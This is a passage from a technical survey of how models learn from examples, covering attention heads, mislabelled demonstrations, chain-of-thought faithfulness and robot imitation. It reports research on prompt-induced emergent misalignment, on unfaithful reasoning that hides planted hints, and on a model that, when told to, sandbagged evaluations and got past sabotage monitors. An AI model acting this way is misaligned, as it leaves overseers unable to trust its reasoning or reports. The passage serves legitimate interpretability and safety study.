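Adding a vector shows that the vector can trigger a task, but not that the model needs those heads when it has real examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether models need them by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average across tasks, which removes whatever was specific to the current task, and then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each.

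Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy. But a head's scores for the two types are correlated, so some induction heads also ranked highly as function-vector heads. When they kept those heads and removed other induction heads from models with over a billion weights, accuracy fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot when they kept the top induction heads.

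Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they used the term for how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads help with those later predictions because long texts repeat names and phrases, but this measure is a poor guide to whether a model can learn antonyms from ten examples.

Induction heads and function-vector heads may have a common origin. In the Pythia models, which were saved at different stages of training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate case. A model saw sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and had to continue the pattern. The heads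 responsible worked like induction heads, but carried a "+1" function instead of copying a token.

Yin and Steinhardt's main result has held up so far. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and a *looped* model, which runs the same layers several times. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples. Removing many induction heads, however, hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

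We can identify which heads are sensitive to the task without knowing what each one contributes. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth. The rule might be "A if the digits add up to more than 7, otherwise B". Some of the task-sensitive heads made the right label more likely, and others made it less likely. Removing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six settings. In one setting, removing both groups together had almost no average effect on how strongly the model favoured the right label, so testing only the whole set would have suggested that these heads did nothing.

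These models were bad at the task to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%, so the result may be weak evidence about models that learn the rule properly. The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group that suppressed right answers about digits supported right answers about antonyms, so a permanent label such as "harmful head" would be misleading.

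*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each example contributes. The researchers blocked attention so that the last token received information from only one example at a time, and extracted a function vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt. The researchers then mixed in examples that fit more than one rule. "Paris → Paris", for instance, fits both "capitalise the word" and "copy the word", while "apple → Apple" fits only the first. The heads put more weight on the unambiguous examples, and more so when the examples could exchange information with each other. This suggests that attention could help a person see which example determined which rule the model followed, at least for simple word tasks like these.

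### Examples with the wrong answers

Wrong answers in a prompt's examples often reduce a language model's accuracy only slightly, although they should do a lot of harm if the model learns the task from those examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 examples of tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by no more than about five points in nearly all of the 12 setups they tested (six models, each used in two ways). The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

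Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the input sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how to lay out the answer. The model can already judge sentiment, so the examples only need to indicate that this is the task.

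A model may pick up only the labels and format of the examples in its prompt, which matters when the examples follow an unusual rule. Suppose an office marks polite complaints as "urgent" and angry ones as "routine", because polite customers tend to leave without warning. A model that learns only the two labels and the format may mark the angry complaints as urgent instead. A person could read the examples easily but would be wrong about what the model had learned from them.

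Todd and colleagues' results show that the finding doesn't extend to every task. With shuffled answers, GPT-J scored 39.1% on words it had got right with proper examples. It scored 5.5% with no examples, so the wrong pairs helped a good deal, but the correct pairing accounted for most of its performance. One likely reason is that a model can choose between "positive" and "negative" without learning anything from the pairs, whereas an antonym could be any word in the language.

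Consistently flipped labels test whether a model can learn a new rule, which random labels can't do because they follow no rule. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), the examples swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate", and the models had to answer in the same way. All the models tested could learn this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that a model could learn flipped labels for financial news, although it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

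*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the opposite for small models. Given flipped sentiment labels, these models followed the flipped labels in 51.6% of cases on one set of reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing between two labels would give. The semantic override rate, which the paper emphasises, had to be exactly zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. Overall, the evidence suggests that models can learn an unfamiliar rule from examples, but that 16 examples may not be enough and some models may not manage it at all.

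### Eight pieces of bad advice

Models can also generalise too broadly from their examples. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code.

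A few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, and report their own tests in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Each prompt contained eight examples of reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

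Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports ones. When the same eight answers appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt when the bad advice appeared as examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when it appeared as documents.

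To find out which part of the presentation mattered, Liu and colleagues rewrote one set of eight financial answers in several ways:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as examples | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, marked as bad examples | 0.0 |
| A log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3 |
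| Documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0 |

Harmless text with the same request produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needed both the bad advice and a cue to continue it.

One objection is that the last two rows only show the model following instructions. A model told to copy a reckless style will be reckless, and Liu and colleagues accept that instruction-following could explain these results. It explains the first row less completely, because nobody asked the model to copy anything there, although a list of examples with an empty space at the end does suggest copying. The eight reckless answers also fit both "give reckless financial advice" and "be reckless", and the second is not an absurd conclusion to draw from them.

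To check whether the model was simply staying on topic, Liu and colleagues removed every question about money or danger from the set of 64. The misalignment rates on the remaining 35 were 28.6% and 31.4%. The results don't seem to depend on the judging model. People who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found misalignment in 31.3% of the sampled answers that followed the financial examples and in none of those that followed the financial documents.

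The effect depends heavily on the model. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between examples and documents (10.9 percentage points for financial advice). Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The open models they tested mostly refused to follow the bad examples or became incoherent.

Even for Gemini, a person could not have predicted the rate of misaligned answers by reading the prompt. Across ten sets of eight financial examples of the same kind, the gap between examples and documents ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points. In an earlier test with one set per subject, bad medical advice led to misaligned answers 4.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for financial advice. The effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight of them and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often.

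There are regularities, but finding them takes measurement. *Belief Dynamics* fitted a model of how behaviour changes with the number of examples and the strength of an added steering vector. On the flipped financial labels, its predictions for held-out cases had a correlation of 0.96 with what the language model did. For fine-tuning, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of a behaviour inside the training domain predicts its rate outside. If $r_{in}$ and $r_{out}$ are those rates, then approximately

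$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{out}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{in}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Models from different families, including Qwen and Llama, fell close to the same line. An engineer who knew $a$ and $b$ could estimate how far a bad habit would spread, but only after fine-tuning the model and measuring the habit itself. Nobody has shown that the same line applies to examples in a prompt.

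The model's behavior was easier to correct than to predict. Liu and colleagues put the bad advice in the user's message and asked the model to continue in the same way, and it gave misaligned answers in 40.0% to 56.2% of cases. They then added a system message, which has higher priority, to mark the advice as untrusted evidence. The rate fell to zero out of 105 answers in all four tests. This correction requires no new examples, but someone must already suspect the old ones. Liu and colleagues did not test it against attacks designed to get around the system message.

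### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps seem to offer an easy way to find out what a model learned from its examples. The same model produces both the explanation and the answer, unlike in the system Lipton described, where a second model explained the first one's moves. The written steps can also affect the answer, because they become part of the input for every later token.

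The steps a model writes may still leave out what most influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. This biased models towards choosing that position for a new question, even when it was wrong, and they then wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer. In another test, the prompt included a hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose C and justified it but almost never mentioned the hint, although they would often have answered differently without it. Models also sometimes make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer, so the answer can't have depended entirely on what they wrote.

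The experiment with option B is closely relevant to few-shot learning because the model picked up a pattern from its prompt and acted on it, but its written reasoning described a different process. Someone who read only the reasoning would have looked for an error in the argument and missed the arrangement of the options.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length do better on tests of this kind. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study in which such models mentioned an artificial cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found a similar advantage in models that also process images. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* found no advantage in tests of more realistic influences on loan decisions. A reasoning model and an ordinary one each had three biases that affected its decisions without appearing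 in its reasoning. The paper suggests that models can easily mention a planted hint because it is explicit in the text, while an ordinary bias is not. If so, a pattern such as "all the examples had answer B" might be somewhere in between, since it is visible in the prompt but not stated.

More capable models won't necessarily be easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

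OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and said Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. So the results make Astra's written reasoning weaker evidence about what it learned, but they do not show that it routinely conceals how it uses examples. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all.

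OpenAI concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought. Removing heads and adding function vectors are two such methods, but they require access to the model's internal activity. Most of the experiments described here used open models with at most a few billion weights, whereas emergent misalignment from examples has appeared mainly in Gemini and Grok, which outside researchers can usually study only through their inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues did try steering a model's internal representations but got a negative result, and they say their evidence doesn't identify a single mechanism inside the model.

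## Robots that take demonstrations as context

Some robots learn in context, as language models do, by keeping a demonstration in their input while they act. At each step, the policy can draw on the part of the demonstration that matches the current situation. Many of these policies use attention, so an engineer can see which moments of the demonstration had the most weight when the robot moved, but it is harder to tell what information the policy used from them.

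### Stacking blocks after one demonstration

In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack two to ten blocks into towers. Each task was one arrangement of blocks, such as A on B and C on D. The arm received one demonstration of an arrangement and had to build it from different starting positions. A hand-written program supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training arrangements, and the tests used 43 new arrangements.

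The policy has three parts. A demonstration network turns the recording into vectors, one for each block at each moment. A context network compares the blocks' current positions with these vectors, attends to the moments that match, and then to the blocks now on the table. A small manipulation network outputs the action.

The manipulation network receives only 14 numbers. Two describe the gripper, and the other 12 are four sets of coordinates, each a weighted average of the blocks' positions. If block C is 10 cm from the gripper along one axis and has a weight of 0.9, and block F is 50 cm away and has a weight of 0.1, the average is 14 cm, so the arm is probably about to act on C. Equal weights would give 30 cm, where there may be no block, and an engineer could treat that as a warning.

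These numbers are much easier to read than a TecNet's sentence, partly because the robot had an easier problem. It received a list of block coordinates instead of camera images. The list kept the blocks in the same order in the demonstration and the new scene, so the network never had to identify which block was which.

Duan and colleagues also trained a version that received only the final state of the demonstration, which is enough to identify the arrangement. The success rates on new arrangements, in percent, were:

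| Stacking moves needed | Hand-written program | Network with whole demonstration | Network with final state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 35.9 |
| 7 | 46.5 | 36.5 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 29.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |

On tasks of up to six moves, the network given the whole demonstration did about as well as the program it was trained to imitate. The version given only the final state fell behind at five and six moves, possibly because the final state doesn't show which block to stack first. Most failures were physical, such as knocking a block off the table. In a separate breakdown of the eight-move tasks, 62.4% of attempts ended in a manipulation failure that the robot couldn't recover from, and only 2.4% ended in a wrong arrangement.

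In another test, Duan and colleagues used a policy whose training included only one order of a four-block tower, with A at the top and D at the bottom. They then gave it demonstrations of all 24 possible orders. Success ranged from 82% to 95%, with 83% for the order in the training set. This shows that the policy had not memorised particular blocks, but the design more or less guaranteed that result because the network applies the same weights to every block. The spread is about what we would expect by chance if each order had 100 trials.

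### Policies that continue a demonstration

Later systems used cameras or depth sensors instead of a list of blocks. One common design treats imitation as predicting the next token. *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) describes how the policy converts a demonstration's observations and actions into tokens, adds the current observation, and predicts the actions that should follow. ICRT, which several newer papers use as a baseline, works this way.

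Other systems start from a pretrained model. RICL adds in-context learning to a vision-language-action model and retrieves relevant demonstrations from a larger set. *ICI-VLA* (2026) splits demonstrations into subtasks so that it can retrieve the part that matches the robot's current phase. *ContextFlow* (2026) generates actions from a demonstration with flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. The paper reports that the method, without fine-tuning, matches fine-tuned vision-language-action models on unseen versions of its tasks.

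Putting a demonstration in the input does not help every model. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a single demonstration gave no overall gain when a language model chose the robot's actions directly. The paper argues that a robot making hundreds of decisions needs the right part of the demonstration at the right time, not just the whole recording at the start.

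### Learning from made-up tasks

This kind of policy needs many varied training tasks, and real demonstrations take a lot of work to collect. In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) avoided most of this work by generating tasks at random. Their program placed two objects in a simulated scene, picked between two and six points on or near them, and moved a gripper from point to point. It then rearranged the objects and repeated the same sequence. The movements accomplish nothing useful, but they are consistent with each other, so the network can learn to predict one from the others. Training used the equivalent of about 700,000 of these movements.

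At test time, Instant Policy receives one or two real demonstrations, which it reduces to ten positions each. It represents the gripper and nearby object surfaces as points in a graph, with links between the demonstrations, the current scene and possible future gripper positions. It starts with random future positions and improves them over several steps, a method called *diffusion*.

Vosylius and Johns tested it on 24 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar and putting a phone on its base. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 71% of trials. After extra training on 12 of the tasks, it reached 82% on the other 12, compared with 31% to 43% for three other in-context designs. A real arm succeeded in 142 of 160 trials (88.75%) across 16 everyday tasks. It stacked bowls and turned a tap in every attempt, but pushed two cans together in only five of ten.

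More demonstrations helped when the test object was shaped differently from the demonstrated ones. Across four such tasks, the success rate was 40% with one demonstration, 52.5% with two, 85% with three and 90% with four. The extra demonstrations used different objects, which presumably helped the policy find the features they shared. Unplugging a charger never worked with one or two demonstrations but worked in seven of ten trials with four.

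The most common failures on the real robot came from the software that separates objects from the background. When one object hid another, the software could lose track of the hidden one. It also sometimes included part of the robot or table with the objects, which led to irrelevant movements. In simulation, the arm occasionally stalled or moved back and forth between two positions. Vosylius and Johns suspect that the demonstrations gave conflicting information in those cases, but they did not test this.

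Instant Policy receives the shapes of objects but not their colours, so we know without looking inside the network that the bowl robot's policy cannot distinguish a blue bowl from a red one of the same shape. The worker could still get apples into the blue bowl by having the separation software leave out the other bowls. The choice of colour would then happen outside the policy, where a person could check it.

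### One recording as a prompt

In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied when a single demonstration is enough. Their Behavior Prompting Policy divides the demonstration into pieces, typically a second long, and merges each piece's image, robot position and actions into one vector. The current observation attends to these vectors, and a diffusion model generates the next movements. In training, one demonstration of a task is the support set and others are the query set.

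In a simulated drawing test, the policy trained on 2,000 computer-generated figures with five demonstrations each, then copied 50 new figures drawn by people. With one demonstration of each new figure, its average error was 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than a version given only a picture of the finished drawing. Its error was also 32.3% lower than ICRT's, mostly because of the diffusion model. In a variant of LIBERO where the robot had to combine familiar actions in new sequences, demonstrations improved success by up to 20.8% compared with written instructions.

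For a fixed total number of demonstrations, training on more drawings worked better than training on more demonstrations of each drawing. Performance on new drawings kept improving until there were roughly 1,000 training tasks.

The laundry results show what happens with too little variety. Patel and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on just three ways to fold a sweater, with about 150 demonstrations of each and roughly 1,000 recordings of corrections. They then gave it new demonstrations of the same three folds. The numbers of successes in 25 trials were:

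| Fold | Written instruction | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 | 19 |
| Right sleeve | 25 | 25 |
| Bottom up | 25 | 15 |

In six of the ten bottom-up failures, the robot folded the right sleeve instead. In the other four, the right arm correctly grasped the bottom of the sweater, but then the left arm folded the left sleeve. The robot generally carried out these wrong folds well, so its mistake was misidentifying the task. Patel and colleagues suggest that the policy may have relied on accidental details, such as a background that appeared more often with one fold. A person watching the demonstration would have no reason to expect this mistake.

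As with TecNets, the choice of training tasks limits what a demonstration can convey. Patel and colleagues point out that the robot will copy the grasp shown in the prompt only if engineers labelled different grasps as separate tasks.

### What an attention map leaves out

Duan and colleagues plotted the policy's attention weights during one run with ten blocks and six stacking moves. The weights were high during about six periods of the demonstration, apparently one for each move. The researchers had expected the policy to attend to two blocks at once, the one to pick up and the one to put it on, but it mostly attended to one at a time. This makes sense because the gripper only aims at one block at a time.

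Vosylius and Johns published similar attention maps for two moments of the phone task, and say the maps show that the model can track its progress. Neither study made a change to test whether the attention would shift in response.

Patel and colleagues tested what their policy's attention to a demonstration depends on by erasing the last three seconds of progress while the policy was copying a drawing. In the run they plotted, attention jumped from piece 11 of the demonstration back to piece 7, which matched the canvas after the erasure, and then moved forward again. If attention had depended only on elapsed time, it would have continued past piece 11, so the test shows that attention depends on the state of the drawing. The policy did not fully recover, however, as erasing raised its average error from 3.35 to 8.83 pixels.

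Even this test doesn't show what information the policy took from piece 7. As in a language model, the output of attention is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i v_i$, and the attention map shows only the weights $w_i$. Suppose two versions of the kitchen robot have identical attention maps, with 90% of the weight on the moment when the worker released the apple. In one version, the value $v_i$ at that moment represents the colour of the bowl below, and in the other it represents the bowl's position. The two robots would behave differently if someone swapped the bowls.

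Attention weights can also be misleading about time. Duan and colleagues' demonstration network combines neighbouring moments before the attention step. Judging by its layer sizes, the vector for one moment can contain information from 16 retained frames, which span about 300 steps of the original recording. In Patel and colleagues' LIBERO tests, some of the weight went to extra learned tokens that contained nothing from the demonstration. Some in-context policies have no attention map. *RoboSSM* (2025), for example, uses a state-space model, which updates a running summary of its input instead of attending back to it.

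Changing the demonstration is a better way to find out what the policy uses. When Patel and colleagues removed the actions from the prompt, the drawings got worse, so the policy was using more than the images. Adding random jitter of about five pixels to the demonstrated line increased the error only from 3.43 to 3.69 pixels, which suggests that the policy does not copy every wobble. Inserting three pauses raised the error more, to 4.26 pixels.

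Researchers could test whether attention to a particular moment causes the movement by forcing the attention weights onto a different part of the demonstration and checking whether the robot draws that part. Patel and colleagues report no such test. They also give no attention maps for the laundry task, where an explanation would have been most useful.

### Probing the plans of imitation learners

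A probe can recover information that an attention map leaves out, such as which object the robot should move. Researchers train the probe on a policy's internal vectors from some recordings and test it on vectors from others.

*ELMO* (2026) used probes to compare its own model, also called ELMO, with two other robot learners, MINT and EDAR. None of these tests involved few-shot learning. ELMO follows written instructions rather than demonstrations in its input, and it trained on full datasets, including nearly 23,000 recordings from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot carries out several instructions in a row. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,200 more demonstrations for its real-robot test. The results are still useful here because the same probing method would work on a policy that learns from a prompt.

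ELMO has two levels. A planner combines the instruction with the camera images and produces a vector, the *plan*, which stays fixed until the situation changes enough to need a new one. A second network turns the plan into movements, using the robot's state and its wrist cameras. MINT and EDAR instead first learn codes for short sequences of actions, then train a policy to predict them.

The researchers took 6,000 starting points from each of three benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN and Blocks, a new test with five coloured cubes in random positions. All the probes were linear, meaning that they could only add up the vector's numbers with fixed weights. For categories, such as the target object, the score was

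$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - p_{\text{maj}}}{1 - p_{\text{maj}}},$$

where $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is right 25% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, the score is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. For quantities such as the gripper's movement, the score was the share of the variation that the probe explained.

ELMO's plans predicted the target object, the skill in use and task progress better than the other models' codes did, but predicted the movement itself less well. The codes from MINT and EDAR contained much the same information as the raw actions, mainly the gripper's displacement and whether it was open. The t-SNE maps were consistent with these results, grouping ELMO's plans by task and the other codes by direction of movement, though such maps can exaggerate clusters.

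This comparison favours ELMO because its plan comes from a network that has already processed the instruction, which usually names the target. The MINT and EDAR codes come from encoders that received the demonstrator's true actions, plus camera images for EDAR, but not the instruction. The complete MINT policy does process instructions, so it could represent the target somewhere the probe didn't cover.

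ELMO also chooses when to make a new plan, and it did so within two steps of 82% of grasps, compared with 21% for random timing. However, early training had steered the model towards replanning when the gripper opened or closed. Without that guidance, the figure was 39%, so the model learned this timing only partly on its own.

### Information that a probe finds or misses

A probe might find the tablecloth's colour in the bowl robot's internal vector just because the tablecloth is in the picture, even if the arm would move the same way on a bare table.

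ELMO's design provides better evidence than the probe. The instruction can reach the movement network only through the plan. On Blocks, all five cubes are always present, so the robot can't guess the target from the scene. ELMO completed 83.0% of the pushing tasks there, which would be practically impossible unless the plan specified the right cube and direction and the movement network used that information. This argument is weaker for LIBERO, where a policy can often infer the task from the layout.

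We still don't know whether the movement network uses the pattern that the probe found. Researchers could test this by first replacing the plan for "push the red block" with the plan for "push the blue block" partway through a run. If the arm changed direction, they could alter only the part of the plan that the probe relies on. *ELMO* doesn't report either experiment.

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that information is missing. Suppose a policy represents a bowl's colour with two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the bowl is blue when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number is related to colour by itself, so a linear probe like ELMO's would do no better than guessing. The policy could still recover the colour by multiplying the two numbers. A more flexible probe would recover it too, but such probes can learn relationships that the policy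 never uses.

The recordings used to train a probe can also be misleading. Instant Policy gathers information from its demonstrations into a small set of vectors, a natural place to look for "blue". If every blue bowl in the recordings were deeper than every red one, the probe would predict colour perfectly even though the policy had never received any colour information. To avoid this, the engineer would need to include deep and shallow bowls of both colours.

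## When the examples fit more than one rule

A few demonstrations usually fit several rules. Suppose that in both of the worker's recordings, the apple goes into a bowl that is blue, on the left and the largest on the counter. "The blue bowl", "the left-hand bowl" and "the largest bowl" all fit, and so do combinations such as "the bowl that is both blue and the largest". These three features give seven rules (2³ − 1), and other features, such as being nearest the kettle, would add more.

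### Scenes that separate the rules

The worker can find out which rule the arm learned by giving it an apple in a scene where the rules disagree:

| New scene | Colour rule | Position rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as in the recordings | Left bowl | Left bowl | Left bowl |
| Small blue bowl on the right, large red bowl on the left | Right bowl | Left bowl | Left bowl |
| Small blue bowl on the right, small red bowl on the left, large green bowl in the middle | Right bowl | Left bowl | Middle bowl |

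If the three rules are equally likely beforehand, choosing between them takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The scene with three bowls provides all of it. The scene with two bowls provides 0.92 bits on average, because it can't distinguish the position rule from the size rule, and the original arrangement provides none.

Repeating the original arrangement doesn't help, however often the arm succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

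$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{rule})\,P(\text{rule}).$$

When all three rules predict the same action, the first factor is the same for each. If an engineer starts out 70% confident in the colour rule, 20% in position and 10% in size, a thousand apples in the left-hand blue bowl leave those figures unchanged. One apple in the three-bowl scene can change them a lot. Suppose the arm follows its rule 90% of the time and goes to each of the other two bowls 5% of the time. If the arm goes to the left-hand bowl, the probability of the position rule rises from 20% to 0.18/0.22, or about 82%.

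One such test can still mislead, because a neural network may combine several features. Suppose the arm in effect gives a bowl 0.4 points for being blue, 0.3 for being on the left and 0.3 for being the largest. It goes to the blue bowl in the three-bowl scene, so the worker might conclude that only colour matters. But in the two-bowl scene, the larger red bowl on the left scores 0.6 and the blue one 0.4, so the arm goes to the red one.

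### How earlier training settles the choice

When the demonstrations fit more than one rule, the arm's choice depends mainly on the few-shot learner's earlier training. If someone swaps the bowls after the worker's two recordings, an arm with a TecNet will probably follow the blue bowl, because the target objects moved around in its training tasks. If engineers had trained the same network on tasks where the target stayed in one place and the objects changed, the arm would probably go to whatever is now on the left. An explanation that mentions only the recordings would be identical for both arms, so a useful explanation has to cover the earlier training too.

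Even a model with no earlier training is limited in which rules it can learn. Tanwani and colleagues' statistical model has no input for colour, so its designers had ruled out "the blue bowl" before anyone recorded a demonstration. Unlike the effects of earlier training, this limit can be seen in the model's list of inputs.

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, Ratner and colleagues explicitly describe earlier training as a *prior*, the set of expectations a learner has before it sees the new examples. They worked on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function (a score for behaviour) that would explain the demonstrator's actions. A great many reward functions can fit the same few demonstrations. Earlier methods narrowed the choice with a short list of features that engineers had picked by hand. Xu, Ratner and colleagues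 instead used MAML to learn the starting weights of a reward network from other tasks.

The comparison with a prior is exact for linear models. Taking a few gradient steps from the starting weights is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on that starting point. The width of the prior depends on the size and number of the steps and on the curvature of the loss. For a robot that adapts this way, the prior is therefore the starting weights, which are as hard to interpret as any other weights in a large network.

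Even if nobody can read the network's prior, an engineer can still measure it by testing the arm. They could give the arm several pairs of ambiguous recordings, run the three-bowl test after each pair, and count how often it chose by colour, position or size. If it nearly always chose by colour, workers would know to take extra care when they wanted it to choose by position. The count might not apply to unfamiliar objects, though, since a network trained only on bowls can make mistakes with cups and plates.

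### The driver and the brake light

More demonstrations don't always help. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained by behavioural cloning sees both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on almost whenever the driver is braking, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. On the road, the network never starts to brake, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it would drive better despite having less information.

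De Haan and colleagues created the problem from the car illustration in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (getting a car up a hill), a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input, which for the Atari games meant drawing it on the screen as a number. Policies given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the policy given the number played worse even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

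De Haan and colleagues cite similar evidence from another group's work with a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove, the one with the past positions covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

Their repair is to train a policy that can ignore any part of its input, then find out by experiment which parts it should ignore. Each input $X_i$ has a switch $G_i$ that is either 1 or 0, and the policy is

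$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X\odot G,\; G]\big),$$

where $X\odot G$ sets the switched-off inputs to zero. Training sets the switches at random, so one network learns to act under every setting. With the 30 inputs that de Haan and colleagues used for Pong, there are over a billion settings. To avoid trying them all, they ran the policy with a limited number of settings and fitted a linear model that estimates how much each switch adds to the score. Where an expert was available, they could instead ask what the expert would do in the situations where the settings disagreed most.

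On MountainCar and the hopping robot, running the policy for tens of episodes was enough to identify the right inputs. On Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policies scored as well as policies trained without the printed number. In Pong, changing the switched-off inputs altered the number but not the ball or paddles. Asking the expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games.

The method needs each input to represent one thing. De Haan and colleagues rotated the MountainCar inputs so that every number mixed several quantities, and the reward fell from −137 to −145 when they ran the policy and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. A TecNet's sentence would have the same problem because its 20 numbers have no fixed meanings, so turning one off would probably remove a bit of everything.

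Each policy in this study learned one task from scratch, often from a large set of recordings rather than a few examples. But as with the bowl robot, low error on held-out recordings doesn't show that a policy learned the right rule, and testing this means changing the inputs so that the possible causes no longer occur together. The bowl problem is easier in one respect. Blue and left occurred together by chance, and the worker can separate them by moving the bowl before a third recording. The brake light comes on because the driver brakes, so the two will keep occurring together however many recordings are added.

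A robot arm can have both problems, because its input often includes its own recent movements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that learn to repeat the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of this confusion. It also notes that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their fix in simplified environments where they had added the misleading signal themselves.

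A later method works without questioning an expert or using a score. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change the state in which each demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. They tested it only on two simple control problems, but in the kitchen, the worker could change the starting state just by rearranging the bowls before picking up the next apple.

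### Robots that ask which feature matters

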